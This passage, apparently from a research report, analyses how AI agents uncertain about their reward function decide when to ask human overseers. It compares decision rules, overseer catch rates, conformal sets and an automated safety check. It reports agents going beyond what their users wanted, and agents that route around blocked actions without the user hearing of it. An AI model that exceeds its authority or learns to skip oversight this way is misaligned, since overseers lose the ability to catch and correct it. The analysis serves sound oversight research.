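At the testers' average catch rate, approval lowers the chance that an action is bad only from 1% to 0.89%. Out of 1,000 requests, the overseer stops one or two of the ten bad ones and refuses about 30 good ones. With a catch rate of 89%, she would stop about nine of the ten. If she caught only 3%, she would refuse good and bad requests at the same rate, and her approval would carry no information.

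Nobody can tell these overseers apart by their approval rates (third column), because the best and worst in the table differ by less than one percentage point.

The robot in the off-switch game would have little reason to wait for an overseer who catches only 13.6% of bad requests.

### Learning from reflexive approvals

A careless approval lets one bad action through. If the agent also learns from it, the damage spreads to later decisions.

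Suppose an agent is freeing disk space. Its main hypothesis is that the user has no use for old log files, and a rival hypothesis, which is correct, is that she needs them. The hypotheses disagree, so the agent asks whether it may delete some logs. If she approves without reading the request and the agent takes her at her word, it discards the correct hypothesis and deletes logs without asking from then on.

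At a catch rate of 13.6%, the true hypothesis has the same chance of surviving one such request and less than a 2% chance of surviving two. The same reflexive approvals would have given the agent the right answer if its main hypothesis had been true, so they fail only when that hypothesis is wrong and the agent most needs correcting.

An agent that lowers a hypothesis's probability instead of discarding it can make the same mistake more slowly. The agent has to assume something about how often the overseer catches bad requests. The table shows how one bad request typically changes the odds of the true hypothesis against the main hypothesis, if the overseer refuses 3% of good requests and her answers are independent (own calculation).

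| Catch rate the agent assumes | Actual catch rate | Odds of the true hypothesis multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 89% | 16 |
| 89% | 13.6% | 0.24 |
| 13.6% | 13.6% | 1.11 |

In the second row, the agent wrongly believes that its overseer is attentive. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, ten requests typically leave the odds against the true one at more than a million to one. An agent that assumes its overseer catches 89% moves toward the true hypothesis only if she actually catches more than about 39% (own calculation).

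Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and advise against treating it as a stable preference.

Anthropic's automated check makes a related error when deciding whether the user has authorised an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes it did so because the user had approved a similar action earlier, but in the article's words, "one approval isn't a pattern".

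Asking the overseer how sure she is would not solve this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. The time they took was more revealing. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. But the 10.8 minutes include the time spent on the repair, and a simple request may need only a quick answer.

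The agent could assume a low catch rate and treat each approval as weak evidence. If the overseer catches 89%, two requests are typically enough to bring the true hypothesis from even odds to 99 to 1. If she catches 13.6% and the agent knows this, it needs about 44 (own calculation). The agent then keeps the true hypothesis in the set, but it has to send her about 40 more requests, mostly about things she has already approved, and she is likely to read those even less carefully.

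## Ways to keep the set and the questions few

Overseers read requests less carefully when they get many and few turn out to matter. Designers can respond by shrinking the permissible set, asking less often or making each question easier to answer. Most remedies do only one or two of these, and all give up some of the protection designers wanted from the extra reward hypotheses.

### Keeping fewer hypotheses

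The most direct remedy is to drop every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. For the earlier agent with 200 rival hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.05%, a threshold of 0.1% removes every rival. The ask rate falls from 98% to zero, but there is a 10% chance that the agent has dropped the true hypothesis. If it keeps 50 of the rivals, its ask rate is still 64%, and the chance that it has dropped the true hypothesis is 7.5%.

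The trade is much better when the probabilities are uneven. Suppose the most likely hypothesis has a probability of 50% and each of the others is half as likely as the one before. The top ten then hold 99.9% of the probability, and the agent can drop the rest at a risk of one in a thousand. A threshold therefore works well only once the evidence favours a few hypotheses. It also requires probabilities, which an agent with an unweighted list doesn't have.

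In *Confidence in preferences*, Hill (2012) lets the stakes of a decision determine how many hypotheses about values count. He orders all the possible rankings of the options by plausibility, which gives a series of nested sets, where each larger set adds less plausible rankings. The importance of the decision determines which set applies, and the agent may choose an option only if it is at least as good as every other option under all the rankings in that set. If no option passes, the agent can defer. Hill compares this to a secretary who takes many decisions for her boss but won't take certain others without his confirmation. The rule is essentially the set-size trigger applied to a list of hypotheses that gets longer as the stakes rise.

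*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) applies the same maxim to uncertain probabilities. An example from *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) shows its appeal. Someone has drawn 15 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and nine were black. A bet on black is worth taking if the chance of black is above 40%. The evidence is just strong enough to reject a chance of 40% in a statistical test at the 10% level, but not in a stricter one. So she may accept the bet for a small sum and be undecided about the same bet at 100,000 times the size.

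The nested sets need a decision rule to determine a choice. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, notes that they can be combined with maximality, a worst-case rule or other rules, and traces the idea to Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982). He compares the sets to circles within a scientific community. A judgement shared by the leading scientists might be enough for a minor decision, while a major one might need every researcher to agree.

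An agent could ask far fewer questions if it considered more hypotheses only when more was at stake. Suppose that 90% of its decisions are trivial, 9% are moderately important and 1% are grave. If it uses only its main hypothesis for the trivial decisions, adds ten rivals for the moderate ones and uses all 200 hypotheses for the grave ones, its overall ask rate falls from 98% to 2.6% (own calculation). It still gets some trivial decisions wrong, but those mistakes do little harm.

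The stakes are hard to measure. In his papers on uncertain beliefs, Hill assumes that the person is sure of her utilities, so she knows how much she could lose. An agent with several reward hypotheses doesn't know this. If old log files are worthless under its main hypothesis, deleting them looks trivial, and the agent never consults the hypothesis under which deletion is a disaster. In his paper on uncertain values, Hill treats importance as an outside input. A designer could do the same by using a rough sign of importance, such as whether anyone can undo the action. The designer could instead use the largest loss under any hypothesis, but then a single hypothesis with extreme losses could make every decision count as grave.

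Hill also gives a way to decide whether a question is worth asking. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill, 2015) considers a person who lacks the confidence that a decision requires. The person compares the cost of deferring with a "cost of deciding", which rises with the confidence required. If the cost of deciding is higher, she defers. Otherwise, she follows her best guess.

This cost of deciding measures the decision maker's discomfort at choosing while unsure, and does not depend on what anyone else knows. Hill uses it to explain why investors pay portfolio managers whose extra information isn't worth the fee. An agent built on the same principle might take up an overseer's time with questions even when the overseer knows no more than it does. The value trigger would prevent such questions.

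### Using a stricter rule

With ten independent hypotheses and 100 actions, moving from maximality to the list rule cuts the set from about 94 actions to ten. If the agent lists its options when it asks, the overseer has far less to read. But the agent asks just as often, and the list rule drops compromises such as D in the five-action example.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. Maximality permits an action if, for each rival, some set of weights makes the action at least as good as that rival, and these weights can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires the same weights for every rival. The intermediate rule lets the weights differ by at most a distance $\varepsilon$ that the designer chooses.

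In the five-action example, C does at least as well as A only when the weight on $r_1$ is at most 0.4, and at least as well as D only when it is at least 0.8. The intermediate rule therefore permits C only if it allows the weight to differ by 0.4 or more between the two comparisons. Jansen and colleagues describe a choice among ten stocks, of which maximality permits three and E-admissibility two. The stock that only maximality permits has the best worst-case expected payoff of all ten, and the intermediate rule permits it at an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.01. Strictly requiring E-admissibility in such a case would exclude a cautious option because of a very small difference in weights.

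They also measure how strongly the set of weightings supports each E-admissible action. An action's maximal extent is the greatest distance between any two weightings in the set that make it best. With two hypotheses, this is the width of the range of weights over which the action is best.

| Action | Best when the weight on $r_1$ is | Maximal extent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
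| D | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |

With more hypotheses, the region where an action is best can be long and thin, and its maximal extent (its greatest length) then overstates its size. The other measure, the uniform extent, is half the width of the largest cube-like shape that fits inside the region. In the stock example, the two E-admissible stocks have maximal extents of 0.15 and 0.2 but the same uniform extent, 0.025, so only the maximal extent distinguishes them.

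An agent could use such a measure to cut its set to one or two actions. But in the example it would drop D first, because the specialists A and B are best over wider ranges. A compromise is often best only in the middle, so ranking by share tends to rank it low.

The shares also depend on how the designer scales the scores and expresses the trade-off. If we multiply every $r_2$ score by 100, B is best over 98.5% of the range instead of 40%. The delivery robot's three-minute detour is better over 75% of the range if its designers ask how many minutes preventing a breakage is worth, but over only 25% if they ask how many breakages a minute is worth (own calculation).

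Counting the hypotheses on a list has the same flaw. If a designer writes down ten slight variants of $r_1$ and one version of $r_2$, ten of the eleven hypotheses will probably favour A. The designer has in effect given $r_1$ most of the weight without any evidence for it.

### Picking one action from the set

An agent can also leave the permissible set as it is and use a second rule to choose from it. Levi recommended security, which means choosing the E-admissible option with the best worst case. The agent could instead use minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. The table shows which of the five actions several rules select, for each rule used to produce the set.

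| Rule for picking | From the list rule's set (A, B) | From the mixture rule's set (A, B, D) | From maximality's set (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | A or B | D | D |
| Minimax regret | A or B | D | D |
| Largest share of weights | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Best worst case, if D is unavailable | A or B | A or B | C |

The last row shows that the mixture rule can remove the safest action before security is applied. Without D, the rule still excludes C, which would guarantee 2, and leaves the agent with two actions that might score zero. Jansen and colleagues discuss a similar case with four options, all of which maximality permits. The two with the best worst-case expected payoff, 0.4, are not E-admissible, and an agent that removes them first can guarantee an expected payoff of no more than 0.3. A designer who cares about the worst case should therefore apply security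 to the set that maximality permits, even though Levi would object to including C.

Security and minimax regret can lead to different choices. In the earlier example of freeing disk space, archiving the folder is the choice under security, because its worst score is half a point higher than the worst score for compressing it. Under minimax regret, the choice is compressing, which never scores more than half a point below the best action.

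The two rules also differ when hypotheses are opposed. Suppose three actions score 0, 5 and 10 under one hypothesis and 0, −5 and −10 under its opposite. Security picks the first action. If we add 10 to every score under the opposite hypothesis, which doesn't change its preferences, security picks the middle one. Minimax regret picks the middle action both times, because adding a constant doesn't change how far an action falls short of the best. Its own weakness is that adding an option nobody takes can change its choice. Between actions that score (8, 0) and (2, 4), it picks the first, but if an action scoring (0, 10) becomes available, it picks the second.

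Hill (2016) distinguishes two attitudes to a choice that can't be put off. One is to rely only on beliefs held with enough confidence, as a government does if it bases climate policy on settled science alone. The other is to act on a hunch, as an entrepreneur might. An agent whose main hypothesis is $r_1$ would choose A if it acted on its hunch and D if it followed a worst-case rule.

With either attitude, the agent can act without asking anyone, so its only remaining caution comes from the rule it uses to pick an action. A worst-case rule protects against every hypothesis on the list, but an agent that follows a hunch acts as if that hypothesis were the only one. Neither agent learns anything from the overseer. If she would gladly have let the agent delete the folder, the agent that always archives loses 5 points each time and never learns that she preferred deletion.

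### Treating near-equal actions as equal

Many questions concern differences too small to matter, such as a choice among 50 routes that score within 0.1 of one another. The agent can remove an action $a$ if it keeps another action $b$ that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse under every hypothesis:

$$r_i(b)\ge r_i(a)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i.$$

In the five-action example, a tolerance of 1 lets D replace C, because D is one point worse than C under $r_1$ and better under $r_2$. At a tolerance of 4, which equals D's worst-case regret, D replaces every other action and the agent has nothing to ask about.

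The agent has to compare each action it removes with one it will keep. At a tolerance of 3, C is close enough to replace A, and D is close enough to replace C. If the agent makes both replacements, it ends up with D instead of A and can lose 4 points, more than its tolerance.

Tolerance affects the ask rate as well as the set. Suppose again that each rival hypothesis independently disagrees with the main one on 2% of decisions, but only a tenth of those disagreements involve a loss larger than the tolerance. The ask rate then falls from 64% to 9.5% with 50 rivals and from 98% to 33% with 200 (own calculation), so it still grows with the number of rivals, but more slowly.

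In the planning experiments described earlier, small samples of policies came close to matching the minimax regret of the full set, so there may be many near-duplicates to remove. But small losses add up. With a tolerance of half a point per decision, an agent could lose up to 500 points over 1,000 decisions without asking anyone. Someone also has to decide how large a difference to ignore under each hypothesis, which again means choosing units.

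### Asking about plans and hypotheses

A single question can cover many decisions if it concerns a whole plan. Suppose a plan involves 30 decisions and the agent would otherwise ask the overseer about 18% of them, or five or six on average. At two minutes per question, this would take about 11 minutes, so reviewing the whole plan saves time if it takes her less than that. She may also engage with it more, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands. But a plan to "free disk space" may not mention the one folder she needs, and the agent may discover that folder only after she has approved the plan.

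The agent can also ask about the hypotheses themselves. Suppose the delivery robot meets many detours that take between one and nine minutes per breakage prevented, with every value equally likely. At first, it has to ask about all of them. If it asks whether preventing a breakage is worth more than five minutes, either answer halves the range. After four such questions, it has to ask about only one detour in 16. If it instead asks about detours as it meets them, it still has to ask about one in five or so after four answers (own calculation).

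This approach suits hypotheses that differ in a few weights. It works less well when the overseer has no view about an abstract exchange rate and would need to see a real case. A wrong answer does more damage, because it affects every later detour. People may also be reluctant to settle matters in advance. In Yan's experiment, most of the standing rules participants wrote told the assistant to ask.

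### Offering people a short list

When an agent must ask, it can offer a small set of options instead of every permissible action. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-containment game. At each turn, a trained AI agent scored the burning tiles from 0 to 1. Players had to choose either the highest-scoring tile or another whose score, after a small random boost, was within $\varepsilon$ of the highest. Their choice ranged from almost none at $\varepsilon=0$ to completely free at $\varepsilon=1$.

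With a suitable $\varepsilon$, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and more than 2% higher than the AI agent. The small gain over the agent is notable because the agent was much better than unaided players. People can help when they notice details that the system lacks, and a short list of actions keeps them from making the worst mistakes.

The game had an agreed score, which the researchers used to find how far to narrow the choice. Designers can't do that when they are unsure about the reward function. Players also couldn't choose a tile outside the list, so they couldn't have corrected the system if it had left out the right one. Ren and colleagues' robot planner avoids this problem by always including a "not listed here" option.

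That planner uses conformal prediction, a method of making sets that contain the right answer at a stated rate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version. The designer takes a collection of solved examples and scores how poorly the model rated the right answer in each, for instance as one minus the probability it gave that answer. With 400 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 361st-smallest score. For a new case, the system keeps every option that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new case resembles the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 scores, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

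In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 paid participants each did one of three labelling tasks with no set, a fixed-size set or a conformal set. Conformal sets improved accuracy more than fixed-size sets in all three tasks, though both kinds contained the right answer equally often. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size showed how uncertain the model was. Participants with conformal sets were also the fastest in two tasks. In the third, labelling emotions, people with no set were faster, probably because reading the options took time.

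Hullman and colleagues warn that the stated rate is an average over cases. If nine tenths of cases are routine, a system could reach 90% by including the right answer in 98% of the routine cases and only 18% of the unusual ones (own calculation). The guarantee also weakens when new cases differ from the solved examples, as they will for an agent that takes on new kinds of task. And the set doesn't show which of its members is most credible, so the overseer must still work that out.

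When an agent is unsure about values, a further problem is that somebody has to supply the right answers for the solved examples. If those answers come from overseers who approved requests without reading them, a set with 90% coverage has a 90% chance of containing what those overseers would approve.

### Screening requests automatically

A separate automated check can examine each request first and allow the action, block it or pass it to a person. Anthropic describes one such check, which has two passes: a quick filter that leans towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter alone blocked 8.5%. Adding the slower review cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. There were only 52 harmful actions, all real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so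 the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be from about 9% to 30% (own calculation).

When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. It stops to ask a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This keeps questions rare, but the person usually doesn't hear about a blocked action. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

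If the check passed its refusals to a person instead, she would have good reason to read them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in Anthropic's test, the check would refuse about eight of the harmful requests and four of the harmless ones. About two thirds of the requests she sees would be harmful, compared with 1% of all requests (own calculation). She would not see the roughly two harmful requests that the check missed.

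The check needs its own criteria for what is harmful and what the user has authorised. Anthropic's version has default categories of harmful action, which users can change, and treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. That default is sensible for commands that destroy data or expose secrets. But if an agent tries to delete log files, the check can identify the deletion as permanent without information on whether the user needs the logs. Two reward hypotheses that value the logs differently would also differ on whether the check's verdict was right.

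A designer who is unsure what counts as harmful could give the check several definitions and have it block any action that at least one of them forbids. This brings back the original problem, because each added definition can block more harmless actions. If each definition wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of the others, ten definitions together block 3.9% of them, 50 block 18% and 200 block 55% (own calculation).

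### What each remedy reduces

The table compares the remedies for one agent. Its main hypothesis is 90% likely, and 50 equally likely rivals each disagree with that hypothesis independently on 2% of decisions. Without any remedy, the agent asks 636 questions per 1,000 decisions. The figures are this report's own calculations from the examples above.

| Remedy | Permissible set | Questions per 1,000 decisions | Effort per question | Main cost |
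|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10 of the 50 rivals | smaller | 183 | less | an 8% chance of having dropped the true hypothesis |
| List rule instead of maximality | smaller | 636 | less, if the agent lists its options | loses compromises |
| Worst-case pick without asking | unchanged | 0 | none | no correction from the overseer |
| Tolerance, if a tenth of disagreements exceed it | smaller | 95 | less | small losses add up |
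| One question per plan of 30 decisions | unchanged | about 33 | more | details stay hidden |
| Automated check that passes on its refusals | unchanged | about 4 | unchanged, but reading is more often worthwhile | depends on the check's view of harm |

The last figure holds only if the check detects mistakes about values as reliably as it detected the harmful actions in Anthropic's test, which is doubtful.

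Designers can combine several remedies. If the agent keeps ten rival hypotheses and also ignores small differences, it asks about 20 questions per 1,000 decisions, which takes 40 minutes of an overseer's time at two minutes each. The chance that it has dropped the true hypothesis is still 8%. If it has, the overseer may never find out, because the agent asks only when the hypotheses it kept disagree.
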